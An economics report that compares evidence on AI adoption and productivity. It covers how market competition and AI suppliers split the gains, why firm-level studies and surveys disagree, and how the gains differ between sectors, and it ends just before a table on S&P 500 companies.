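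Retail fits the model best, because many shops sell the same goods and shoppers can easily compare prices. Nielsen and colleagues put the margin on selling and delivering the product in the low single digits, which is consistent with strong competition. But a low margin does not guarantee that shoppers will receive the savings from AI. Online platforms that control what shoppers see earn margins of 70% to 90% on advertising, and a retailer might spend its savings on a better place in their search results.

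The consultants disagree about banking. Nielsen and colleagues describe it as an oligopoly that regulation protects from new entrants. McKinsey points out that about a third of the world's $70 trillion in consumer deposits earns almost no interest, because people rarely change banks. If AI agents moved 5 to 10% of that money to the accounts with the best rates, banks' profits from deposits could fall by 20% or more. This loss would come from customers' use of AI, regardless of how much banks saved with their own.

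Evidence from earlier technology supports McKinsey's view. Hitt and Brynjolfsson cite a study of banking by Steiner and Teixeira, who found that computers created enormous value but also let in new competitors and pushed prices down. Because every bank could buy cash machines, none could keep the benefit for itself. Banks may keep their cost savings from AI for as long as depositors don't move their money, but market concentration alone probably won't protect those savings.

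Drug companies have a better chance of keeping the gains from AI, largely regardless of how many of them there are. AI reduces the cost of discovering a drug, which the company pays years before it sells anything. A company with a patent sets its price by what buyers will pay, and cheaper research doesn't change that. The company should therefore keep the saving at first, though it may later shrink if cheaper discovery also helps competitors develop rival treatments.

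Concentration is a poor measure of competition. When only one firm in the duopoly adopts AI, its share of units sold rises from 50% to 57%, so the market becomes more concentrated even though the price falls. An economist who saw only the market shares might wrongly think customers were worse off.

The link between AI and concentration has also weakened. Firooz and colleagues find that between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in AI hiring was associated with a rise of eight percentage points in the leading firm's share of industry sales. Between 2019 and 2025, they found no detectable link. In their explanation, large firms adopt AI first because they can afford its fixed cost. As AI gets cheaper, those firms use more of it, but smaller firms also start to adopt it and win back customers.

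In their model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. The current US rate is about 18%, so they expect further adoption to reduce concentration. That forecast is fragile because the version of the model they fitted to US data has an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak.

None of these studies directly tests this view by comparing prices before and after adoption in concentrated and competitive markets. Without that test, the prediction for retail rests on sound theory, the prediction for pharmaceuticals depends on patents, and banks could either keep the gains or pass them on.

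### What the suppliers take

The company that sells the AI can take part of the gain before competition among its customers divides the rest. In the duopoly, a firm whose rival already has the tool would pay up to 160 a year for it, because it would earn 484 with the tool and 324 without it. A single supplier that controlled the technology could charge each firm a flat fee of just under 160. After paying, each firm would keep about 324, well below the original 400. The supplier would collect almost 320, nearly twice what the tool adds to the two firms' combined profits, because each firm is also paying to avoid being the only one without it.

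Competition among suppliers prevents this, and so far that competition has been strong. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Developers that offer the best performance at a given price usually hold that position for only a few months.

Prices have fallen very fast as a result. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for a few hundredths of a cent a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), estimates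 the decline at about 47% per quarter across five tests of mathematics, science and games.

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. This is much slower than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold decline, probably because they track the cheapest way to do a fixed task, while the OECD follows prices across the market. A firm gets the full benefit of the faster decline only if it keeps doing the same work and switches to the cheapest model that can do it, but many firms want the newest model.

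A lower price also doesn't guarantee a lower bill. Suppliers typically charge by the token, a small piece of text, and AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price halves while a firm uses three times as many tokens, its bill rises by 50%. A usage charge adds to the cost of each unit the firm sells, so the firm passes much of it on to its customers in higher prices, whereas a flat subscription comes out of the firm's profit, at least at first.

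The model developers don't keep all of this money. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The companies that receive such payments face much less competition. The OECD reports that three providers had 74% of the cloud computing market in 2023 and that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Teece's argument fits well here because chips are harder to copy than models.

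Bain expects $1.5 trillion of its $4.7 trillion, about a third, to arise among technology suppliers, including makers of chips, data centres and AI models. The brief gives the total without the calculation, and the figure would be too high if chip supply caught up with demand and prices fell.

Sierra and Decagon sell AI agents that handle customer-service requests, and charge for each request the agents resolve. Nielsen and colleagues warn that such suppliers can also take the most profitable part of an older firm's business and leave it with the difficult cases. The older firm's sales may hold up for a while even as its margin disappears.

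### Gains that rivals cannot copy

The argument holds only if competitors can get the same saving. If the second firm in the duopoly can't match it, the first keeps its profit of 576 and customers receive only 2 of the 6 saved on each unit. Even the consultants who expect competition to erode most gains list several things that could prevent copying.

Proprietary data is the usual example. Nielsen and colleagues distinguish between a fixed collection of records, which they expect AI to make less valuable, and data a business generates continuously. Visa's payment network processes more than 257 billion transactions a year, and each one helps improve its fraud detection. A competitor could license an equally good model but would lack Visa's transaction data. Bain makes a similar case about medical imaging, where profits are going to health systems and device makers that already have the scans,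 the regulatory approvals and a place in doctors' routines.

Scale can also protect a gain. McKinsey makes an exception to its general argument where AI replaces a cost per unit with a large fixed cost. Suppose a system costs $12 million a year and saves $6 a unit. A company that sells one million units a year loses $6 million by using it, while one that sells ten million gains $48 million. The larger company can cut its price and win more sales, which spreads the fixed cost over more units. This would fit the European finding that large firms gain most from AI, but the advantage shrinks if the system becomes cheap enough for smaller firms.

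With network effects, a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A new marketplace with excellent AI still has few buyers and sellers, so an established one has less reason to pass on its savings.

These examples show that some firms have strong positions, but most of those positions predate today's AI. Visa was very profitable before generative AI existed. Showing that AI pays off for such a company would require knowing how much *extra* profit it brings, which the consultants don't report.

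Firooz and colleagues tested the data argument in their model by letting firms improve AI with their own records, which gives large firms an extra advantage. Concentration in the model still rose at first, then fell as smaller firms adopted AI. This result is theoretical and describes whole industries, so an individual firm with unusual data could still stay ahead. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* concludes that the effect on competition depends on the sector, the firm's size and its access to inputs such as data.

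## Why published studies disagree

European firms that use AI produce about 4% more per employee than similar firms that don't, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. American factories that adopted AI lost 1 to 2% of their productivity, and most executives in four countries noticed no effect. All three results could be correct, because the researchers used different definitions of AI use, comparison groups, outcome measures and years. Firm-level data are also so noisy that researchers can draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same estimate.

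### What counts as using AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In November 2025 it widened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used "in any of its business functions". *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that 7% of firms said yes to the old question in early 2025, and 17% said yes to the new one at the end of the year.

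Castellacci attributes the difference between these two figures to the wording of the question, but the figures are also most of a year apart. By late 2025, the old wording already gave about 10%, so roughly three points of the ten-point difference came from growth and seven from the new wording.

The change in wording also altered the comparison between sectors. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the measured rate rose by 10.6 percentage points in professional services, an increase of about half, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, where it more than doubled. These figures imply that professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one. A manufacturer that uses AI to write advertisements but not on the production line counts as a user only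 under the new wording.

In Eurostat's survey, firms in 32 European countries report whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. On average, five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. Bick and colleagues predict from the European pattern that 34% of US firms would have been using AI for some purpose in early 2025, twice the share measured with the reworded Census question. They suspect that a list of specific technologies picks up uses that one general question misses.

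Two other US surveys produce figures of 41%, the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs, and 78%, the share of the labour force employed by firms whose executives say they use AI. Allen thinks the gap between these figures and the Census count comes mainly from firm size, since firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers.

Firm size can't explain most of the gap between 18% and 78%. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the figure rose only from 18% to 32%. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI. That is still more than 40 points below 78%. To explain the rest of the gap, Allen suggests that firms may still take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior executives may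 feel pressure to say they use AI.

How a study defines AI use affects its estimate of the return as well as its count of users. PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* reports European Central Bank research which found that 70% of surveyed firms use AI but only about 7% use it intensively. If the intensive users gained 10% in productivity and the other users gained nothing, a study of all users would correctly find an average gain of about 1%, while a study of only intensive users would correctly find 10%.

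More intensive use doesn't guarantee a gain, though. In a survey of 534 heads of mid-sized French companies, 77% said their firms used generative AI (Reuters, *French mid-sized firms adopt AI but see few gains, survey shows*, 2026). Only 17% of those users reported saving time, and only 23% of regular users did.

Castellacci found that only four of 44 recent studies record what firms use AI for, and only one compares results between purposes. A firm may use one AI tool to cut costs, another to win customers and a third to develop new products. The first two should reduce costs and raise sales, but the third may earn nothing for years. An average over all three is a poor estimate of the return on any one of them, so Castellacci proposes studying individual applications instead of whole firms.

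A statistical office could measure how much the definition matters by asking a random half of its sample the narrow question and the other half the broad one. It would also ask every firm how many hours staff spend using AI and for what purpose, then link the answers to the firms' accounts. If the estimated return to AI differed between the two halves by more than chance would explain, the difference would come from the wording.

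### Firms that buy AI and firms that build it

France's statistical office asked about 9,000 firms whether they had used AI in 2018, and whether they had bought it or developed it themselves. Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity*, linked the answers to the firms' accounts from 2011 to 2019. Among firms with more than ten employees, 9.9% had bought AI and 3.2% had developed it. Since only 11.4% used AI, more than half of the firms that developed AI must also have bought it.

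Calvino and Fontanelli first compare value added per worker in 2019 among firms of similar size, age, industry and region. They then control for IT specialists, IT training for other staff, fast broadband and other business software. They also control for each firm's productivity in 2011, when hardly any French firm could have been using AI. This last control removes any lead that AI users already had in 2011.

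| French firms | Lead over other firms, simple comparison | Lead with all controls | 95% confidence interval, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI users | +4.8% | +2.7% | −2.8% to +8.5% |
| Firms that bought AI | +4.6% | +2.2% | −3.6% to +8.5% |
| Firms that developed AI | +13.3% | +11.2% | +0.2% to +23.4% |

The productivity lead of firms that buy AI halves and is not distinguishable from zero, while firms that develop AI keep most of theirs. Calvino and Fontanelli conclude that AI users as a group are more productive mainly because productive, highly digital firms choose AI. They reach the same conclusion in a later version, *AI Users Are Not All Alike* (2024), and, according to Castellacci, in the version published in 2026.

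The French and European estimates are almost the same. Aldasoro and colleagues find a lead of 2.8% for European firms that report using AI, against 2.7% in France. Their headline gain of 4.1%, from the comparison with US firms, also lies well inside the French confidence interval. The results seem to contradict each other because Calvino and Fontanelli describe the French 2.7% as insignificant, while Aldasoro and colleagues describe their 4.1% as a causal gain.

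Selection may also explain why large firms appear to gain most. In the simple French comparison, the lead associated with AI was about 12 points greater at firms with at least 250 staff than at firms with fewer than 20. With controls, the difference fell to 3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The advantage of building over buying is uncertain too, because the confidence intervals for buyers and developers overlap widely. To test whether AI caused the developers' lead, Calvino and Fontanelli used the share of IT workers in each industry in 2011, which helps predict which firms later developed AI. They estimated a gain of about 18%, but the confidence interval runs from −2% to 42%. Industries with many IT workers may also have become more productive for reasons other than AI.

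Some developers may sell their AI, and if so, part of their lead is income from those sales rather than a return on using AI. Calvino and Fontanelli considered this but favour the explanation that developers have the skills to make AI work. IT specialists worked at 59% of developers, compared with 23% of buyers.

Results may also vary more among firms that buy AI. Fontanelli, Guerini and colleagues (2025) found that AI made productivity growth more erratic at French firms that bought it, but not at firms that built their own. The effect was weaker at buyers with more IT engineers and technicians. If the average gain among buyers is small, some may therefore have done well while others lost money.

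Only six of Castellacci's 44 studies compare firms that build AI with firms that buy it. Most of the others cover only one of these groups or do not distinguish between them. Patent records identify only firms that develop AI, and a supplier's customer records identify only firms that buy it. Babina warns that inventing AI and using it are different activities. A patent study and a study of ChatGPT customers can disagree because they cover different companies.

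Firms can also buy AI and use it in a way that nobody in their market has tried, which Castellacci calls co-invention. KPMG came close to this by buying an assistant from SAP and giving it the firm's own records. None of the 44 studies measures co-invention, although it may be the best option for most firms, because they cannot build a model as good as those they can rent.

A randomised trial would be the best way to remove selection. A government could offer free AI subscriptions and installation help to randomly chosen firms, then compare all the firms that received the offer with all those that did not. If changes in revenue per employee have a standard deviation of 20%, the trial would need about 400 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4% rise in productivity, and about 6,300 in each group for a 1% rise. If some firms ignored the offer, the average effect would be smaller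 and the trial would have to be larger.

Without a trial, researchers can use differences that existed before the technology arrived. In *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Agyekum proposes grouping Canadian firms by the share of their payroll that, before ChatGPT, went to work generative AI can do. The method then divides the difference in outcomes, here productivity growth, by the difference in adoption rates, as Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study does.

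That calculation assumes that exposure affects productivity only through AI use, which may be false if, for example, office work changed for other reasons after the pandemic. Agyekum has tested the method on 20,000 simulated firms with a known AI effect, and its estimates were close to the true effect. There are no results for real firms yet.

### Productivity, profit and capital

The choice of outcome can change a study's conclusion even when researchers agree on which companies use AI. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) examines companies that sell AI medical devices. The record of these devices is unusually reliable because US regulators must clear each one before it reaches patients. Companies that brought them to market had higher labour productivity, and the effect grew with each new device. The effect on profit margins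 was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis, which Shermatov and colleagues think may be because competitors pushed prices down. Companies that sell AI products are not typical users, but an economist studying these firms could conclude that AI pays by measuring productivity, or that it makes no clear difference by measuring profit margins.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds that companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. This comparison is descriptive and doesn't correct for selection, meaning other differences between the companies that adopted AI more deeply and those that didn't.

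The average can also differ from the result at a typical firm. US finance chiefs' answers about revenue and headcount imply an average productivity gain from AI of 1.8% in 2026. But the *AI Survey Appendix* to the paper by Baslandze and colleagues reports a median of zero, so at least half of the firms gave answers that imply no gain. This agrees quite well with the four-country survey, in which 60% of executives expected no effect on productivity over the next three years.

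#### Can both accounts of capital deepening be right?

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the European gain in output per worker to capital deepening, mainly because employment did not fall. But Baslandze and colleagues find that capital deepening explains only a small part of the US gain. Employment can also hold steady when total factor productivity rises, so steady employment is not evidence of whether capital deepening or total factor productivity raised output per worker.

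If capital's share of income is 0.3, capital per worker would have to rise by about 14% to explain a 4.1% gain on its own. AI users in the European sample invested more per employee than other firms, but their fixed assets grew at the same average rate. Aldasoro and colleagues also control for assets and investment when they estimate the 4.1%, so recorded capital can explain little of it.

Counting rented AI as capital could help defend their account, since a subscription does much the same job as software a firm owns. The median small US firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026. Growth accounting normally assumes that an input adds as much to output as it costs, so for a firm with value added of $125,000 per employee, this spending would explain a gain of about 0.3%. Adding it to the capital that Baslandze and colleagues already count would raise capital's share of the 1.8%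 gain from about 15% to about 30%.

Both accounts can therefore be right only if "capital" also includes most of the staff time that goes into data, training and new ways of working. On the usual definition, Baslandze and colleagues have the stronger case. Aldasoro and colleagues could check this by applying the same calculation to the firms in their sample, whose accounts record fixed assets. For a full answer, firms would need to record subscriptions and time spent redesigning work separately, and researchers would need to report output, prices, pay and profit for the same firms.

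### Old data and new agents

Much of the best firm-level evidence covers AI that companies have since replaced. The French survey covers 2018, the American factory data end in 2021 or 2022, and the European and Danish data end in 2024. About one French firm in nine used AI at the time of the 2018 survey. By the start of 2026, more than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, according to the Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026). The bank still describes the productivity gains as limited, and most of these firms use general-purpose tools for support work such as sales and administration.

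The tools themselves have changed even more. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

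An improvement of this size can turn a loss into a profit even if the firm changes nothing. Suppose a company usually pays a freelancer $1,000 for a project. It tries an AI agent first, spends $100 on checking the result, and hires the freelancer if the work isn't good enough. Before the cost of the AI itself, a 2.5% success rate saves an average of $25 in fees, for a net loss of $75 per project, while a 41.3% success rate saves $413, for a net gain of $313. A manager who tried this in 2025 and gave up was right at the time, but giving up now could cost the company money. The example is somewhat favorable to AI because freelance projects, unlike much office work, come with a clear brief and a finished product to check.

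Rice and Guerrini offer the most direct evidence that the results depend on the period studied. They compared AI adopters with matched non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release. They used a language model to search 340,361 investor calls, and it agreed with human readers on 87% of 500 test sentences.

| Difference in yearly growth at adopters | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
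| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points (borderline) |
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Employment | −0.3 points, not distinguishable from zero | −0.7 points |

The recent gain in revenue per employee could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 3.3 points. The three-point swing between the periods is harder to attribute to chance. Rice and Guerrini attribute it to both the start of the upturn that the J-curve predicts and AI's greater ability to replace labour.

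Comparing the earlier and recent periods doesn't separate the effect of better technology from that of longer experience. A company that adopted AI in 2020 is counted in both periods and had more experience in the second, so its results might have improved even if the technology had not. Companies that adopted AI after 2022 may also differ from earlier adopters.

Rice and Guerrini warn that talking about AI is not the same as adopting it. Many of their non-adopters probably use AI without mentioning it to investors, which would make the measured effect too small. When they counted only the clearest statements as adoption, the estimated slowdown in employment growth over the whole period rose from 1.4 to 2.7 points. US technology companies also account for much of the slowdown in revenue growth, which is no longer distinguishable from zero when they are excluded.

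#### More code and faster progress

Newer agents can greatly increase people's output without increasing its value as much. Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's securities filing, as described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but in October the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

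Anthropic may be getting more out of AI than DeepMind, but the two companies also measured different things. Anthropic counted code, while DeepMind tracked how fast its models improved. An engineer can produce 45 times as much code while the project still waits for computing time, experimental results or a decision about what to try next. DeepMind's finding may already be out of date. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

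Researchers could separate the effects of better technology from those of longer experience by comparing firms that have used different tools for the same length of time. For example, they could compare the second year of firms that adopted chatbots in 2023 with the second year of similar firms that adopted agents in 2025. A company that gives agents to some offices several months before others would provide a cleaner test. In both cases, researchers should measure something customers pay for, such as completed contracts or software in use, because lines of code and numbers of documents would mostly measure activity.

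### The main estimates compared

The estimates below use different scales. Aldasoro and colleagues measure a firm's one-time gain in level, while Rice and Guerrini measure a difference in yearly growth. McElheran and colleagues measure the effect of a typical difference in the amount of AI used. The two executive surveys record what managers believe AI has done.

| Study | Sample | Years | Definition of AI use | Outcome | Estimate | Design |
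|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | About 12,000 EU firms a year | 2019–2024 | Big data analytics or AI in at least part of the business | Revenue per employee | +4.1% (0.4% to 7.8%) | AI use predicted from similar US firms |
| Calvino and Fontanelli | About 8,400 French firms | 2018–2019 | Software or equipment with AI, bought or developed | Value added per employee | Buyers +2.2%, not distinguishable from zero; developers +11.2% | Controls for digital skills and earlier productivity |
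| Rice and Guerrini | 1,296 listed adopters and matched firms | 2010–2025 | Evidence of AI use in two quarterly calls in a row | Growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 points a year before ChatGPT, +1.6 after (borderline) | Matched firms, before and after adoption |
| McElheran and colleagues | US manufacturing plants and firms | 2012–2021 | Index of AI use in production | TFP | −1.3% to −1.9% for each standard deviation of AI use | Controls; the same firm over time |
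| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 firms in four countries | Three years to the end of 2025 | Any use, as reported by executives | Sales per employee | +0.29% over three years | Executives' own estimates |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 US finance chiefs | 2025 | Any spending on AI | Revenue per employee | +1.8% when asked directly; +0.6% implied by other answers | Executives' own estimates |
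| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers | To the end of 2024 | Use of chatbots, with or without the employer's encouragement | Earnings and hours | Close to zero; effects above 2% ruled out | Users and non-users, before and after ChatGPT |
| Raymond and Dillon | About 5,400 large firms | From 2023 | Purchase of GitHub Copilot | Hiring of technical staff | −36% (−3% to −65%) | Contract review dates as an instrument |

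## Why the size of the gain differs between sectors

AI use varies widely between sectors. In early May 2026, 19.8% of all US firms used AI, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, 33.9% in finance and about 14% in retail. By early October, the overall rate had reached 24.6%, and the rate in health care was 27.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The pattern is similar in Europe, where rates in construction, transport, hotels and restaurants are generally below 12%, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal.

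These rates measure the number of users, and a sector with many users may still gain little. The total gain, before owners, customers, workers and suppliers divide it, depends first on what a firm spends its money on.

### How much of a firm's cost AI can reach

A simple formula gives the saving on labour:

saving as a share of total cost = labour's share of cost × share of work affected × time saved on that work × share of the freed time put to use.

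The table applies it to a law firm and a grocery chain. All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the result does not subtract the cost of the AI.

| | Law firm | Grocery chain |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of total cost | 70% | 12% |
| Share of work that AI affects | 50% | 15% |
| Time saved on that work | 30% | 30% |
| Share of the freed time put to use | 60% | 60% |
| Saving as a share of total cost | 6.3% | 0.32% |

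The AI tools work equally well in the law firm and the grocery chain, but the law firm saves about 19 times as large a share of its costs. This is because a grocery chain spends most of its money on the goods it resells, and most of its staff stock shelves or serve customers.

However, the two savings are almost the same as a share of profit. If the law firm's profit is 30% of revenue, the saving raises it by about 15%. If the grocery chain's profit is 2% of revenue, its much smaller saving raises it by about 16%. The grocery chain's owners therefore have as much reason to want the saving as the law firm's owners, though they are more likely to lose it to competition.

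The formula also leaves out savings on anything except labour. Suppose goods make up 75% of the grocery chain's costs, and better sales forecasts let it buy 0.5% less by reducing food waste. That saves 0.38% of total cost, more than the savings from all the office work. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, finds that image recognition and process automation are the kinds of AI most strongly associated with labour productivity in Europe. Both are useful in factories and warehouses, where chatbots have few uses. Part of that link may exist because more productive firms are more likely to adopt these tools. Eurochambres, the association of chambers of commerce that published the study, also advocates more support for AI adoption.

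Researchers estimate the share of work exposed to AI by rating which tasks it can do. These ratings predict use fairly well. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), the share of workers who use generative AI ranges from 5% to 87% across 143 occupations, and use has a correlation of about 0.7 with one common measure of exposure to language models. Exposure to older machine learning does not explain who uses generative AI, so the sectors that gained from the earlier technology may not be the ones that gain now. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that exposure still predicts which workers use generative AI after controlling for skills, industry and type of workplace.

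The share of freed time that workers put to use is much harder to estimate, and it may differ between sectors as much as exposure does. A shop assistant who finishes the stock report twenty minutes early still has to stay until closing time, while a lawyer can start on another case if there is one. But a law firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when its lawyers work faster, unless it finds more clients or changes how it charges.

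### What a mistake costs

Task ratings measure whether AI can do a task, but usually not the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose a task takes an hour of labour at $60. With AI, someone only has to check the result for 15 minutes, which saves $45. If one more serious mistake per hundred tasks gets past the checker, using AI saves money only when such a mistake costs less than $4,500.

An online shop can accept that risk for its product descriptions, but a hospital calculating drug doses or a law firm checking a merger contract cannot. If the hospital or law firm spent 45 minutes on checking instead of 15, it would save only $15 per task. Two sectors with equal exposure to AI can therefore have very different gains.

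Mistakes reduce the gain from AI only where it makes more of them than people already do. Where it makes fewer, the expense of mistakes is a reason to use it. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, AI support helped find more cancers without more false alarms. Health care's above-average adoption rate also suggests that expensive mistakes do not keep a sector from using AI altogether. Hospitals and clinics also have many letters and schedules to write, and mistakes in these are easier to correct.

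In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues add that a firm may hold back because its customers depend on its accuracy and mistakes can spread through supply chains. They also cite a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which slow adoption is best when a new technology might do serious damage, because users learn about the danger before everyone depends on the technology. A cautious sector could therefore be choosing sensibly even though it shows a smaller gain for some years.

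### Whether the data and methods exist

AI also needs recorded information to work with. A law firm's contracts are already text, while much of what a builder knows about a site may never have been written down. Retailers are in between. Zeng and colleagues point out that retailers quickly installed computer systems for stock and checkouts, but that recommending products with AI takes years of customer data.

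Even a firm with good records may be in a field where nobody has yet made AI work well. Zeng and colleagues measure a field's "domain AI readiness" by how often its patents also fall into AI categories. Using more than 50 million Chinese patent applications, they rank the patent classes outside AI each year. They score these classes from 0.1 for the bottom tenth to 1 for the top tenth, with 0 for classes that never appear alongside AI.

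A company's readiness is the average score of its patents. Their example is a company with one patent in a class that scores 0.8, six in a class that scores 0.5 and three in a class that scores 0.6:

(1 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.56.

They then compare over 3,000 listed companies with their own past between 2016 and 2022. Each company also has an index of AI capability, which combines mentions of AI in its annual report, its AI-related assets and the share of its job advertisements that ask for AI skills. In the main estimate,

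effect of one more unit of capability on next year's revenue per employee = −3.0% + 2.7% × readiness.

One unit is a large difference, about 1.6 standard deviations. The table shows the result at both ends of the readiness scale. The "field only" rows hold each company's mix of patents fixed, so readiness changes only when the field itself changes.

| Effect of one more unit of AI capability | Readiness of 0 | Readiness of 1 |
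|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee | −3.0% | −0.2% |
| Revenue per employee, field only | −7.7% | +0.5% |
| TFP | −3.0% | −1.4% |
| TFP, field only | −5.7% | −0.9% |

Readiness clearly matters for revenue per employee, and more so when it changes because the field itself changes. When it changes because a company moves its own research into other fields, the estimate is not distinguishable from zero. The table hardly supports Zeng and colleagues' further claim that the overall effect of AI capability is positive in ready fields. Even at full readiness, three of the four estimates are below zero and the fourth is barely above it, so on these figures being in a ready field mostly helps a company avoid a loss.

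To deal with selection, Zeng and colleagues use regional AI policies, such as subsidies, as an instrument for AI capability. This makes both the estimated benefit of readiness and the estimated loss without it more than ten times larger. The estimates imply that one more unit of capability would cut revenue per employee by about 69% in a field with no readiness, which is not believable. A typical difference in policy changes the capability index by only about 4% of a standard deviation, so the method magnifies the effect of any other difference between regions, much as it did with the American factories.

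The capability index's keywords for AI assets include computers, servers, software and websites, so a company that replaces its office computers can look as though it has invested in AI. Patents are also a weak measure for companies that rarely file them, such as banks, shops and law firms. The data end in 2022, and a general-purpose language model can now draft letters for a funeral home or a shipping company without any patents linking AI to either business, so readiness in this sense probably matters less for office work than it did. It should still matter for making drugs or machine parts.

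A field's readiness for AI can change quickly. The patent class for machine tool parts rose from the second-lowest tenth of classes by readiness in 2016 to the top tenth in 2022. A toolmaker that decided in 2016 to delay investing until its field was ready would have waited six years at most.

### Why size matters more in some sectors

The fixed cost of setting up AI shuts out more firms in some sectors than in others. If organising records and testing the system cost $200,000, a law firm that saves 6.3% of its yearly costs recovers that money within a year once those costs exceed $3.2 million. A medium-sized law firm can therefore afford the project. A grocery chain that saves 0.32% would need yearly costs of about $62 million to recover the money as quickly, so an independent grocer cannot afford it.

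Adoption rates fit this reasoning. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) reports that in Germany, 23% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 57% in the largest size class. Bonney and colleagues find rates of 50% to 60% among very large US firms in information, professional services and finance. Yu and colleagues add that large firms can better afford a project that fails. They also cite Svanberg and colleagues, who found that most possible uses of computer vision would not pay if each firm had to build its own system.

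Subscriptions remove much of the fixed cost, so firm size may come to matter less. PYMNTS reports European Central Bank research which finds that large firms are more likely to use AI, but that intensive use is more common among smaller and younger firms. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) adds that adoption is especially high among firms founded around or after late 2022. These firms could organise their work around the new tools from the start.

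### Deep adoption in the largest US companies

Yu and colleagues measured how deeply companies use AI by having a language model, GPT-5-mini, score the passages about AI in each annual report from 1 to 5. Their sample was 510 companies that were in the S&P 500 index of large US companies at some point between 2016 and 2025. A score of 1 means no sign of current use, 2 exploration, 3 use in particular products or processes, 4 full use with expected financial results, and 5 deep integration across the business.

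In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. The table gives the 2025 distribution for about half of the industry groups.

| Industry group | 1: No use | 2: Exploring | 3: Pilot | 4: In production | 5: Deep integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 0% | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Technology hardware | 5% | 5% | 24% | 24% | 43% |
| Semiconductors | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
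| Commercial and professional services | 7% | 14% | 43% | 21% | 14% |
| Pharmaceuticals and biotechnology | 8% | 16% | 64% | 4% | 8% |
| Diversified financials | 2% | 7% | 61% | 22% | 7% |
| Health care equipment and services | 6% | 11% | 51% | 26% | 6% |
| Retailing | 24% | 12% | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| Energy | 55% | 14% | 23% | 5% | 5% |
| Banks | 8% | 0% | 85% | 8% | 0% |
| Utilities | 48% | 13% | 35% | 3% | 0% |
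| Materials | 37% | 26% | 37% | 0% | 0% |

Technology companies make up about two-thirds of the companies with deep integration. Yu and colleagues report the same share for scores 4 and 5 combined, but their sector figures imply less than half. Many of these technology companies sell AI, so their scores partly reflect their products.

US law forbids false statements in annual reports, which discourages exaggeration, but it doesn't require companies to describe every tool they use. Netflix and Apple both score 1 in all ten years, although Netflix's recommendations have long relied on machine learning. Sector averages are more reliable than individual scores, and their correlation with the Census survey is 0.76.

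#### Higher margins without higher productivity

Yu and colleagues compare each company with its own past and with other companies in the same year. Each figure below is the difference between a company and one of the same kind with a score of 1.

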